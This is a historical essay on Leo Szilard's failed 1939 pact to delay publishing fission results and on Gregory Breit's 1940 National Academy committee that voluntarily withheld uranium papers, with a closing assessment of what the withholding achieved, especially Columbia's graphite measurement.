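# Gregory Breit's 1940 committee and the voluntary withholding of fission papers

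## Fission and the failed secrecy pact of 1939

Gregory Breit's committee was a small group of American physicists who, from the summer of 1940, read papers on uranium fission before journals printed them and held back those they thought would help an enemy. Breit worked at the University of Wisconsin. No law required editors and authors to send the group papers, but they had agreed to do so well over a year before the United States entered the Second World War. People who write about AI now cite the arrangement as a precedent. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, had tried with a few friends to get laboratories in four countries to delay their fission papers, but this earlier attempt, the 1939 pact, failed within weeks.

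### The number worth hiding

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for it in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch interpreted it over Christmas. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) explain in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how scientists and the press received the discovery, that each split releases about 200 million electron volts, while the most energetic chemical reactions yield only a few. Useful energy, or an explosion, requires vast numbers of fissions. Physicists therefore wanted to know whether a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, the uncharged particles that cause fission. If it does, one fission can set off others in a chain reaction.

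Let ν be the average number of neutrons that a fission releases, and f the fraction of them that cause another fission. The rest escape through the surface of the uranium or are captured by nuclei that do not split. Each generation of fissions is k = νf times as large as the last. Below k = 1 the reaction dies out, at 1 it holds steady, and above 1 it grows. To sustain the reaction, the share of neutrons wasted can be at most 1 − 1/ν. The table applies these formulas to the values of ν under discussion in April 1939, and then to a hypothetical arrangement of uranium that wastes 60 per cent of its neutrons.

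| Neutrons per fission | Largest share that can go to waste | k at 60% waste | What 1,000 fissions become after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Columbia University's estimate) | 50% | 0.8 | about 110 |
| 2.5 (roughly the true value) | 60% | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 3.5 (the middle of the Paris estimate) | 71% | 1.4 | about 29,000 |

A chain reaction in such an arrangement would die out if the Columbia figure was right and run away if the Paris figure was right. Anyone deciding whether a government should fund uranium research needed to know ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission, and few laboratories had both the equipment and the interest to measure it.

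The number of neutrons wasted depends on the materials. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element whose nuclei contain different numbers of neutrons: 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Niels Bohr, the Danish theorist, argued in February 1939 that slow neutrons split only the rare isotope. Uranium-238 captures many neutrons as they slow down. Fission neutrons start out fast, so experimenters add a moderator, a light material that slows them. Szilard's *Memorandum* (1939), written for President Roosevelt that August, compared the process to a billiard ball losing speed when it hits another. A moderator also captures some neutrons, and a good one has a small absorption cross section, the measure of how readily it captures them. In 1939 nobody had measured carbon's cross section well enough to say whether it would work as a moderator.

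### Szilard's plan and Fermi's objection

Szilard had wanted such an agreement since before fission was discovered. He thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, and two years later he proposed to F. A. Lindemann, head of physics at Oxford, that physicists share results in the "dangerous zone" only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The proposal was received coolly, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the fullest account from the archives. British physicists thought, correctly, that the reactions Szilard had in mind would not work. They also suspected him of wanting money because he had patented the idea, although he then persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

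Fission revived the plan for secrecy. By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where the leading nuclear physicist was Enrico Fermi of Columbia University, a refugee from Fascist Italy. Szilard sent word to Fermi through Isidor Rabi, a Columbia colleague, that the subject ought to stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, estimated the chance at ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if one may die of it. According to Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

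On 2 February Szilard wrote an oddly tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, the other physicist he thought likely to look for fission neutrons. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He said that some physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication, that they had not decided, and that he would cable if they did. He did not ask Joliot to promise anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, on other business. He mentioned that he was working on fission but did not bring up secrecy.

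The experiments came out as Szilard feared. With $2,000 borrowed from a friend he rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn used it at Columbia to bombard uranium with slow neutrons. They detected fast neutrons, which had to be new because the ones they had sent in were slow. Fermi's group found the same by another method. Both groups sent their reports to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued with Fermi in Washington over whether to publish. Fermi held that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. He arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

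The three then learned that Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had just reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought this settled the matter, since there was no secret left. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought that if the Americans kept silent, they would know Joliot's results while Joliot did not know theirs, which would force him to agree to secrecy. Neither man yielded, and they left the decision to George Pegram, who headed the physics department.

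While Pegram thought it over, Szilard's friends recruited other physicists. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled Paris with the terms. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish priority, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Weisskopf sent a similar cable to Patrick Blackett in Manchester, warning of a "remote but not negligible chance" of grave misuse in Europe. Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly agreed, and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Eugene Wigner at Princeton wrote to Paul Dirac for support, adding that American physicists might lose out if only they kept to the scheme. Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that fission could produce a devastating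 explosion, and doubted still more that physicists could keep an important result from military experts. He went along anyway and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold its papers. John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined.

### Why Paris refused

Around 5 April the French team cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. Szilard wrote back at once, and Joliot replied that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish now.

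Part of the trouble was that Szilard had promised to cable if the Americans took any steps, and for eight weeks no cable came. Kowarski later testified that the team "considered that probably the whole idea was abandoned". Szilard had no good reply to this, because his own side had agreed on nothing he could report until the second half of March.

In their cable, the French gave a more specific reason. On 24 February Science Service, an American news agency, had published a story about Richard Roberts and his colleagues at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, who had seen neutrons coming from uranium. The agency's writer had emphasized the possibility of an explosive chain reaction. Szilard answered that these were delayed neutrons, which the fragments give off some seconds after the split. They are too few to sustain a chain reaction, and he considered the result harmless. He added that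 Roberts's group had now promised to cooperate. He was right about the physics, but a second Science Service story, of 16 March, had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie work. Weart thinks it very likely that the Paris team had seen this story. To them it would have looked as though the Americans had already published and received the credit.

The team also doubted that everyone would comply. As far as they could tell, two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group were promoting an unprecedented pact, and Fermi had given no hint in his letter that he supported it. Weart suggests that the team might have taken the plan more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. Szilard could reply only that the Americans were holding their papers.

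Joliot's group also worried about funding. They hoped to develop industrial nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb, and feared losing financial support if others published first. Weisskopf's scheme protected priority because the journal would hold a dated manuscript, but a patron deciding on a grant in 1939 could not read it. The French also thought that manuscripts circulating among four countries would eventually reach Germany and the Soviet Union, even if every laboratory kept its word. Szilard did not address that objection in his cables, and in his February letter he had conceded that nobody could stop physicists from discussing the subject among themselves.

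Most of this list comes from what the team remembered later. The closest to a contemporary explanation is Joliot's letter to Szilard of 19 April, which gives fewer reasons. Joliot wrote that laboratories outside Szilard's circle were working on the question, and that journals and newspapers had already explained what fission might mean for energy. He said these were his only reasons. He did not mention money or credit, but he probably would not have dwelt on them when turning down a colleague. He accepted an agreement in principle, provided it included every laboratory able to work on the problem. No pact could have met that condition literally, because some of those laboratories were in Germany.

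*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), Henry Smyth's official American history, tentatively traces Joliot's refusal to a different cause, a single letter in the *Physical Review* submitted while some Americans were still outside the pact. The French cable, which Weart found in Szilard's papers, is the better evidence, and it cites the Science Service story instead. Both accounts may refer to the same work, since Roberts's group also described the delayed neutrons in a letter to the *Physical Review*, and Smyth may have heard of that work second hand.

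Pegram now decided that the Columbia papers should be published. Weart reports that he thought secrecy hopeless and did not know how many people Szilard's friends had won over. Szilard recalled that the decision was also based on Rabi's discovery that Maurice Goldhaber, at the University of Illinois, already knew the Columbia results. Rabi took this to mean that they were known all over the country, but Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, under a pledge of secrecy. The papers appeared on 15 April.

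Weart judges that the plan came "within an inch of success". That seems generous, because Fermi and Bohr had both consented against their judgement, Pegram had not consented at all, and one refusal was enough to release everybody. Szilard still had some hope. In July he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still stop publishing certain kinds of paper later, as "a sort of second line of defense".

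### After 22 April

On 7 April the French sent *Nature* their estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, which the journal printed on 22 April. The figure was too high. In notes dated the next day, Szilard thought it almost certain that the number was about two, a less alarming figure because it made a chain reaction look barely possible.

Germany reacted within days. On 24 April Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, physical chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the War Office about the possibility of an explosive. Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, wrote separately to the Reich Ministry of Education, which convened a conference on 29 April that resolved to secure all the uranium in the country. According to Badash and colleagues, Germany was the only power to enter the war with a military office devoted entirely to fission. In Britain George Thomson of Imperial College took the French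 paper to the government, and by 26 April a minister was asking the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain Belgian uranium. The British effort then slowed because senior advisers doubted that a bomb was feasible.

The effect of the French results in the Soviet Union is less certain. Badash and colleagues write that Soviet scientists reacted as scientists elsewhere had, and cite a report that Igor Tamm told students a bomb could now destroy a city. Weart says only that the news "may" have played a part in the letters on uranium that Igor Kurchatov and others sent to the Soviet Academy of Sciences at about that time.

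It is hard to say how much time silence would have gained. American newspapers had been writing about atomic explosions since the winter, and German physicists could have measured the number of neutrons released per fission themselves. But the paper of 22 April clearly gave scientists in Germany and Britain published evidence to show officials.

### The government declines

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. Szilard had by then turned to the government. A letter that he drafted and Albert Einstein signed led Roosevelt to appoint the Uranium Committee, which first met on 21 October under Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard hoped that the committee would take charge of secrecy. He proposed to Briggs that a special fund pay extra salary to young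 physicists who gave up publishing, since they had not yet made their names and were giving up the most.

The attempt at a secrecy pact in 1939 failed. In April 1940 Szilard wrote to Joliot again, saying that much had changed in a year and that he was now inclined to delay publication if others would. He and a few colleagues were also asking journals to hold individual papers. The Uranium Committee met on 27 April (Smyth gives the 28th). Szilard recalled that Briggs had at first wanted to leave him and Fermi out because these matters were secret. Szilard did attend and raised the question of publication. The only answer came from an observer, Admiral Harold Bowen of the Naval Research Laboratory, who suggested that the scientists working on uranium get together and censor themselves as they thought necessary.

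## How the 1940 review of papers worked

Bowen's suggestion left open who would do the censoring. Breit took the question to the National Academy of Sciences, which had just elected him a member. The Academy is an independent society of eminent scientists whose charter obliges it to advise any government department that asks. Its operating arm is the National Research Council, which had a division for each broad field of science, and Breit sat on the committee of the Division of Physical Sciences. Neither body could give editors orders, but editors would take a letter from the Research Council more seriously than one from Szilard.

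### From a proposal to a committee

Breit had met Szilard and Wigner in Berlin years before, and long conversations with them had alerted him to the danger of fission papers. In the telephone interview *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), he said that he then proposed that the division's committee keep track of the fission problem. He recalled that some of those present were sceptical, and that one of them, the physicist Lee DuBridge, later admitted to him that he had been wrong.

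Smyth dates the proposal to the division's April meeting, while Weart's history of the episode puts it around the beginning of June. April is almost certainly right, because by 30 May Szilard knew that the division had already appointed Breit, Pegram and Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia to look into uranium. Breit began writing to editors in early June. This order also fits *The Academy in World War II*, a chapter of the National Academy of Sciences' own history, in which Breit makes his proposal in the spring and the Academy and the Research Council set up a joint Advisory Committee on Scientific Publications in June. That was the formal name of the Reference Committee, which advised journals in every field of military interest.

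Luther Eisenhart, a Princeton mathematician, chaired the committee, according to both Smyth, writing five years after the event, and the Academy's history. In 1975 Breit recalled that Eisenhart had chaired only the meeting and that Frank Jewett had become the committee's chairman. Jewett was president of the Academy at the time, which may explain the confusion. I give Breit's account less weight because he was recalling events from thirty-five years earlier.

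Breit chaired only the first subcommittee, which covered uranium fission and for which Smyth lists six members. He recalled describing its subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. The Academy filed its correspondence under "Nuclear Physics and Isotopes", which supports his account.

| Member of Breit's subcommittee | Employer | Also on the Reference Committee? | On the government's Uranium Committee from summer 1940? |
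|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory Breit (chairman) | University of Wisconsin | Yes | Yes |
| Jesse Beams | University of Virginia | No | Yes |
| Lyman Briggs | National Bureau of Standards | No | Yes, as chairman |
| George Pegram | Columbia University | Yes | Yes |
| Harold Urey | Columbia University | Yes | Yes |
| Eugene Wigner | Princeton University | No | No, but Breit often consulted him |

Szilard was not on Breit's committee, although he had pressed for such a body longer than anyone. Breit recalled writing to Fermi, Wigner, Urey and others but leaving Szilard out because there was some prejudice against him. Citizenship may also have mattered, since neither Szilard nor Fermi was yet an American citizen and neither became a member, whereas Wigner was already a citizen. Szilard had asked Urey to organize a separate committee to regulate fission papers, and Urey offered him a seat on it that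 June.

Breit consulted people he trusted, none of whom had been formally cleared, and others did not always agree with his choices. He had a great deal of trouble over Hans Bethe, the German-born theorist at Cornell, because someone in a high position feared Bethe was unreliable.

### What happened to a paper

An editor who was unsure whether to print a paper on fission sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to all the committee members and asked whether the journal should publish it. When they had replied, he told the editor the outcome. If the members thought the paper harmless, the journal printed it as usual. Otherwise the journal held it, and Breit let only a limited number of fission researchers see it.

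The sources differ on which papers editors sent to the committee. According to Smyth, they referred only the doubtful cases. According to Weart, Breit's letters asked for papers relating to fission in general, and in the Academy's history the journals likewise agreed to submit all papers on uranium. An editor who referred only doubtful cases could miss a paper whose importance only a specialist would see. The *Physical Review* had probably missed one such paper, a letter on neptunium. Its publication in mid-June drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped settle the argument in favor of secrecy. Neither Smyth nor Weart mentions a written standard for judging papers or explains what Breit did when committee members disagreed.

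The *Physical Review* had a simple procedure for delaying a paper, which appears in Szilard's correspondence with Tate. In February 1940, before Breit's group existed, Szilard submitted a paper on chain reactions in uranium and carbon. The journal sent him a dated card acknowledging receipt, and its publications manager confirmed that her office would keep the manuscript and send it to the printer only when he released it. Editorial work continued in the meantime, and on 2 April Tate wrote that the journal would publish the paper but that Szilard should shorten it, particularly the introduction.

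### Why authors and editors went along

Authors could legally ignore the committee's verdict. Some scientists had doubts about the procedure, but editors and leading physicists agreed to it within weeks, mainly because of the war. Germany had overrun the Netherlands and Belgium in May, and in June its troops were pursuing the defeated French army. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, wrote to Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis".

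It also helped that nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office at the *Physical Review*, so an author he turned away had few other places to publish. British, French and German physicists were no longer publishing on fission, so an American who held back a paper was much less likely to see a foreign rival print the same result.

To compensate authors, Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, in a book or otherwise, with the original date of each and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. As in the 1939 pact, the dated manuscript in a journal's files would protect the author's priority. But Breit could not say when the papers would appear, or promise that a future government would allow publication. In 1945 Smyth still only hoped that they could be printed "at least in part".

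Szilard took the dates seriously enough to keep his own evidence. A few days after submitting his paper on uranium and carbon, he found a mistake on page 21 and rewrote the page. He was not sure that he had sent the correction to the journal, but he had mailed himself a photographic copy, postmarked 21 February 1940. In May 1946 he sent that page to Tate as proof and proposed changing the date of the whole paper from 16 to 21 February, although the later date was to his disadvantage.

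Having a paper's date on file did little to help a physicist who needed a job the next year. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student at Columbia, had agreed in April 1940 to hold back his doctoral thesis when it was already in proof. Szilard had foreseen this problem. In October 1939 he proposed extra pay for young physicists in a letter to Briggs, enclosing his memorandum *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939), and explained that the idea came from his experience of delaying the Columbia papers that March. It was part of a larger plan in which universities would release some younger physicists from teaching for a year or two to work on uranium at four or five laboratories. Their pay would include something for the papers they could not publish. By May 1940 he wanted to include higher salaries in the budget for his and Fermi's experiments, because he thought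 withholding papers would damage his collaborators' careers.

Neither Smyth nor Weart reports that anyone set up such a fund. War work may have made one less necessary. Breit, who spent part of the war working on fuses and magnetic mines, thought that many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the Army's programme to build the bomb, had wanted the project partly because it let them pursue their scientific interests and advance their postwar careers.

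### From fission to 237 journals

The Reference Committee's work extended well beyond physics. According to the Academy's history, within a year it secured the cooperation of 237 scientific journals, in every field of research related to national defence. The National Academies' *Central Policy Files 1940-1945* (1981) lists files for reference committees on aeronautics, applied mechanics, communications, medicine, metallurgy, microwaves and nuclear physics. The Academy used "reference committee" for both the separate panels and the whole. Other files concern the review of conference programmes, the distribution of unpublished manuscripts, and a question about withholding information on preventive medicine, a field in which secrecy could itself do harm.

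TIME magazine reported that the Academy had publicly announced "voluntary censorship" for all American scientific publications. It added that the *Physical Review* had so little new and nonsecret research to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice. The drop in issues is not a measure of the committee's work, because physicists who had moved into war research had less to submit.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the papers the committee reviewed or withheld. The Academy's history cites its annual reports for 1940–41 and 1941–42 on the committee's work, but gives a figure only for journals. Smyth and Weart give no total either. The archive list includes a "Survey of Papers Withheld" from 1944–45, the most likely place to find one. Without a count, nobody can work out what share of papers Breit's subcommittee stopped, or compare fission with metallurgy or medicine.

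### Government members and official secrecy

Weart writes that physicists carried out the procedure "with no government participation". Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, also describes physicists restricting publication without the government's urging or participation. They are right about who had authority, since no official ordered the scheme and an editor could leave it at any time. But Briggs was a federal official, and after the government reorganized the Uranium Committee that summer, five of the six people reading fission papers for the journals also belonged to that committee, which advised the government on fission. Weart's description may be accurate for the first weeks, when the division's small group on uranium consisted of Breit, Pegram and Beams.

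Briggs had intervened earlier. On 23 May 1940 Szilard told Tate that Briggs, as chairman of a committee with representatives from government departments, had asked him to delay two manuscripts on uranium and carbon. Szilard was partly responsible for the request. In a letter to Briggs the same day, he called it the course "upon which we decided" on 27 April. Even so, Tate now had an official's request to hold papers, and Szilard warned him that more were likely to arrive and might raise "questions of principle".

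In June 1940 Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a body of civilian scientists and officials under Vannevar Bush that organized weapons research, and placed the Uranium Committee under it. Official classification began in August, when the NDRC, at its second meeting, adopted the Army's and Navy's procedures for secret information, with the stricter rule to apply where they conflicted. Whoever produced a document gave it a provisional grade, and the NDRC's secretary made the final decision. Chief investigators signed secrecy pledges, and key employees needed clearance from the service that sponsored their work. The NDRC also introduced compartmentalization, which limited each person to the classified information his own task required. Scientists in the Manhattan Project later complained about this rule and often blamed the military for it. Quist points out that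 scientific administrators had introduced it first, to persuade the armed services that academics could keep secrets.

Classification bound those who worked for the NDRC or received its secrets, while Breit's subcommittee could stop a paper by a physicist who had no connection with the government. Most people working on fission in the summer of 1940 had no such connection, so in those first months voluntary review was the only check on most American fission papers. The NDRC signed its first uranium contract, for $40,000 with Columbia, only on 8 November 1940, and by November 1941 it had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000.

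The official system then took over the subcommittee's work. As physicists joined war projects, they stopped sending papers to journals, and Smyth reports that referrals to the subcommittee fell "practically to the vanishing point". The new Office of Scientific Research and Development absorbed the NDRC in June 1941 and kept similar rules. A year later the Army took charge of the bomb project and tightened them. The Reference Committee continued its work in other fields. It dealt with the federal Office of Censorship in 1942, and Breit's arrangement was still nominally in effect, in modified form, in June 1945. The Academy's files on ending the censorship date from that year.

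### The plutonium letters

In January 1941, Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl sent the *Physical Review* a short letter from Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, and produced neptunium, element 93. Some of it decayed into what they suspected was a new element, number 94, later named plutonium. In March, Seaborg, Wahl and Kennedy sent a second letter that confirmed the discovery. The journal did not print either letter until April 1946.

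Breit's subcommittee may have reviewed these letters, but this is not established. They arrived while the scheme was running and were the kind of paper it was meant to withhold. The catalogue entry for the American Physical Society's *Physical Review records, 1940-1947*, which consist mainly of Breit's and Tate's correspondence about withholding papers, lists Seaborg as a correspondent. But it does not mention the plutonium letters, and he may have written about something else. The authors could also have asked for the delay themselves, as Szilard had. The University of California received an NDRC contract that winter or spring, so official secrecy may have played a part too. In APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), the physics editor Robert Garisto credits the decision to the editors of the *Physical Review* and does not mention Breit. I suspect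 Breit saw the letters, but they are not reliable evidence of how his subcommittee judged a paper.

Their release is much better documented, because Garisto found the correspondence in the journal's archives. On 5 March 1946 Tate wrote to Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, which owns the journal. He was sending the printer a group of papers "voluntarily withheld from publication during the war", and attached a list of 18. Since the subject had once been secret and the papers might attract criticism, he offered to let Condon stop them. Condon, who by then also directed the Bureau of Standards, replied three weeks later. He agreed that further delay would only interfere with research, but he wanted every possible check because of the "spy scare hysteria". He suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the Manhattan Project's committee on declassification.

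Tate wrote to Tolman on 29 March that the authors all favoured publication and that, in his judgement, the letters disclosed nothing that readers could not already find in Smyth's official history. He added that it was probably too late to stop the shorter ones. Tolman replied on 4 April that he thought a paper of this kind was the author's property, and that neither author nor editor had any legal duty to consult anybody about it. But the Espionage Act might still apply if a paper disclosed something it should not, so he thought a prudent editor would take advice, and he recommended John Ruhoff, who ran declassification for the project. The journal stamped the reply as received on 8 April. No record shows whether Tate consulted Ruhoff before the April issue came out with many of the papers in it, including both plutonium letters.

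Breit had arranged how to hold a paper, but apparently not who should release it. Nobody in the letters that Garisto quotes proposes asking Breit's subcommittee, although its members knew why journals had held such papers. Keeping the promise to authors depended on an editor who remembered the manuscripts and was willing to take some risk over them. The promise was kept for the discoverers of plutonium, and Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

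Tate's list is the closest thing to a count of withheld fission papers, but it is probably incomplete. It covers only one journal and seems to omit Szilard's paper on uranium and carbon. Tate told Tolman in March that every author on the list had agreed to publication, but Szilard did not answer Tate's inquiry until 24 April. Szilard thought authors should not have to decide whether a paper was safe for national defence, and he suggested that Tate ask Tolman. Tate sent him to Ruhoff instead, explaining that Tolman preferred not to make such recommendations. Szilard then studied the official declassification guide, which was secret, and concluded that nothing in his paper needed to stay secret.

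Authors and editors did not keep the choice for long. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, restricted nearly all information about atomic weapons and the production of fissionable material from the moment anyone, in or outside the government, created it.

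## What the withholding achieved

The two successes historians cite most often are the withholding of Columbia's measurement of carbon and of a letter by Louis Turner of Princeton on the element later named plutonium. Individual physicists held both back at Szilard's urging, before Breit's subcommittee was at work. The same happened with Szilard's own reactor paper and Anderson's thesis.

| Work | Who stopped it | Who else had the idea or result |
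|---|---|---|
| Szilard's paper on a reactor of uranium and carbon | Szilard, February 1940 | French, German and Soviet groups had the general idea |
| Anderson's thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons | Anderson, at Szilard's request, late April 1940 | Anderson had himself published on a closely related question |
| Columbia's value for carbon's absorption cross section | Pegram, after Fermi had refused Szilard, spring 1940 | Heisenberg had assumed the same value in December 1939 |
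| Turner's letter on uranium-238 | Turner, at Szilard's request, late May 1940 | German physicists in July 1940, British in early 1941 |
| McMillan and Abelson's letter on neptunium | Nobody; it appeared on 15 June 1940 | German physicists by May 1941 |

The subcommittee's own decisions are much harder to assess, because Weart names none of the papers it passed or withheld and the plutonium letters of 1941 are only probable examples. Arguments about whether secrecy worked are therefore mostly about what Szilard achieved by persuasion in the first five months of 1940.

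### Szilard's reactor paper and Anderson's thesis

Szilard calculated in his paper how a reactor of uranium and carbon would behave and concluded that it had a strong chance of working. Weart thinks that publishing the paper would have stimulated reactor research in several countries. But the general idea was not secret. According to Weart, French, German and Soviet groups had concluded by February 1940 that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable moderator.

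They knew less about how to arrange the materials. In an even mixture of uranium and moderator, uranium-238 captures many neutrons before they have slowed down. Separate lumps of uranium avoid much of this loss, because the neutrons slow down in the moderator between them. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates Szilard's best layout, a lattice of uranium spheres, to July 1939, so his February 1940 paper almost certainly used it. Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures, and in 1940 they concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which has a larger share of uranium-235 and was extremely hard to make. They found the lattice almost at once in 1943, after spies reported that the British and Americans were working on reactors with natural uranium. In Germany, Heisenberg's group used layers until its last experiment, in early 1945, although a rival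 group under the Army physicist Kurt Diebner had been building lattices of uranium cubes since 1942. Foreign physicists may have had more to learn from Szilard's paper than from any other withheld paper.

Anderson's thesis was probably a smaller loss to foreign readers. JF Ptak Science Books' *Partial Bibliography on Nuclear Fission and Transuranic Elements* (2015) lists an article by Anderson, "Resonance capture of neutrons by uranium", in the *Physical Review* for 1940. Resonance capture, uranium-238's strong absorption of neutrons at particular energies, would have been a large part of a thesis on neutron absorption in uranium. The thesis may have had better data, but Anderson had already published on its subject.

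### The carbon measurement

In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi used four short tons of graphite at Columbia to measure carbon's absorption cross section. They found it was extremely small, so carbon might work as a moderator. When Szilard suggested keeping the value secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. Pegram then had second thoughts and asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi agreed.

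Weart argues that withholding the carbon report may conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. German physicists gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which contains a rare isotope of hydrogen and was always in short supply. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, calls the carbon report probably the most important of the voluntarily withheld papers, for the same reason. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, a survey of early reactor experiments, also blames an experimental error by Bothe for the turn to heavy water.

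The most thorough test of this argument is by Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, who translated the German reports and recalculated the results. Bothe and Jensen built a sphere of graphite 110 centimetres across from the purest material that Siemens made in quantity. They put a neutron source in the middle, lowered the sphere into water and measured how the density of slow neutrons changed with distance. This gave them the diffusion length L, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread before a nucleus absorbs them, which came to 36 centimetres. They calculated the absorption cross section σₐ from

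σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²),

where N is the number of carbon atoms per unit of volume and σₛ is the scattering cross section, a measure of how readily carbon deflects neutrons. The result was 9.2 millibarns (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres). To find out how much of this was due to impurities, they burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and measured the absorption of the 3.3 grams of ash. The ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns, so they attributed the other 7.5 to carbon itself.

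| Source of the figure | What it describes | Absorption cross section (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg, December 1939 | Pure carbon, from theory | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 | Pure carbon, measured | 3.0 |
| Karl-Heinz Höcker, Berlin, April 1940 | The most that a uranium-carbon reactor could tolerate | 7.8 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | Siemens graphite | 9.2 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | Carbon alone | 7.5 ± 1 |
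| Manhattan Project, 1942 | Pure carbon | 4.9 |
| Park and colleagues, modern data | Siemens graphite | 7.7 |
| Park and colleagues, modern data | Pure carbon | 3.2 |

Bothe's measurement went wrong in two ways. First, he used a scattering cross section of 4 barns where the modern value is 4.9, and since σₛ is in the denominator, this made the absorption about a fifth too high. Fermi relied on the same faulty measurement, made at Columbia in 1935. Second, the Siemens graphite contained about seven atoms of boron per million atoms of carbon, and boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that four or five per million double the absorption. Much of the boron escaped as vapour when the graphite burned, so the ash did not reveal it.

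The best argument for Weart's view is that publishing the Columbia value in 1940 would have given the Germans a reason to distrust Bothe's result. The number itself would not have been new to them, because Heisenberg had already assumed 3 millibarns and Bothe had set out to check it. But a measurement by Fermi that agreed with Heisenberg's theory and contradicted Bothe's result would have suggested that Bothe's graphite was impure.

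But German physicists suspected impurities anyway. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle reported that the Siemens graphite contained boron, possibly enough to explain the whole discrepancy, and that some of the boron could have evaporated during burning. Bothe apparently never saw this report, but the Army knew about the boron. In its February 1942 review, the Army acknowledged that the true cross section was probably smaller than Bothe's, but still rejected carbon because it considered purer graphite "practically impossible" to produce.

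Park and colleagues think the Army was right. Siemens had made its best graphite from American petroleum coke, and those imports stopped in January 1940. German steelmakers were short of coke of any kind. Purity was a serious problem in the United States too, and Smyth lists the supply of pure moderator among the three main questions still open in June 1940. In January 1941 Fermi burned a graphite sample and, like Bothe two weeks later, found less than half the absorption he expected in the ash. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping. Herbert MacPherson disagreed. He was a physicist at National Carbon, which had analysed the graphite for Szilard but not made it. EPJ H's summary of this research, *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* (2025), states that the tests dissuaded both Fermi and Bothe from using graphite. This overstates the effect on Fermi, because Columbia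 considered other moderators but kept working on graphite.

The Americans solved the problem in the winter of 1941–42, when physicists visiting a small company in Pennsylvania learned of a local petroleum coke with unusually little boron. A test assembly of graphite made from this coke reached k = 0.995 in May 1942, just short of a self-sustaining reaction. The government then gave the graphite its highest production priority and took over the capacity of the largest manufacturer, which was to deliver 250 tons by the end of the year. Fermi's reactor in Chicago ran on 2 December. A German reader would have learned none of this from the April 1940 value if it had been published. That value was probably right by luck, since the boron in Fermi's graphite should have raised it.

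Some evidence points the other way. In 1947 a former Siemens factory director wrote to Heisenberg that the company could have supplied purer graphite at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg replied that it probably could have, if the authorities had been interested enough. Park and colleagues suggest that the director was thinking of hotter furnaces, which drive off metals but leave boron behind. Their case is also stronger for 1942, when the German economy was under severe strain, than for 1940. In March 1940 Georg Joos told the Army that carbon was the most promising moderator, and that carbon made from sugar was nearly free of boron. In June Bothe still wanted to build a test reactor with carbon. An American paper that summer might have persuaded officials to pay for the search for pure material.

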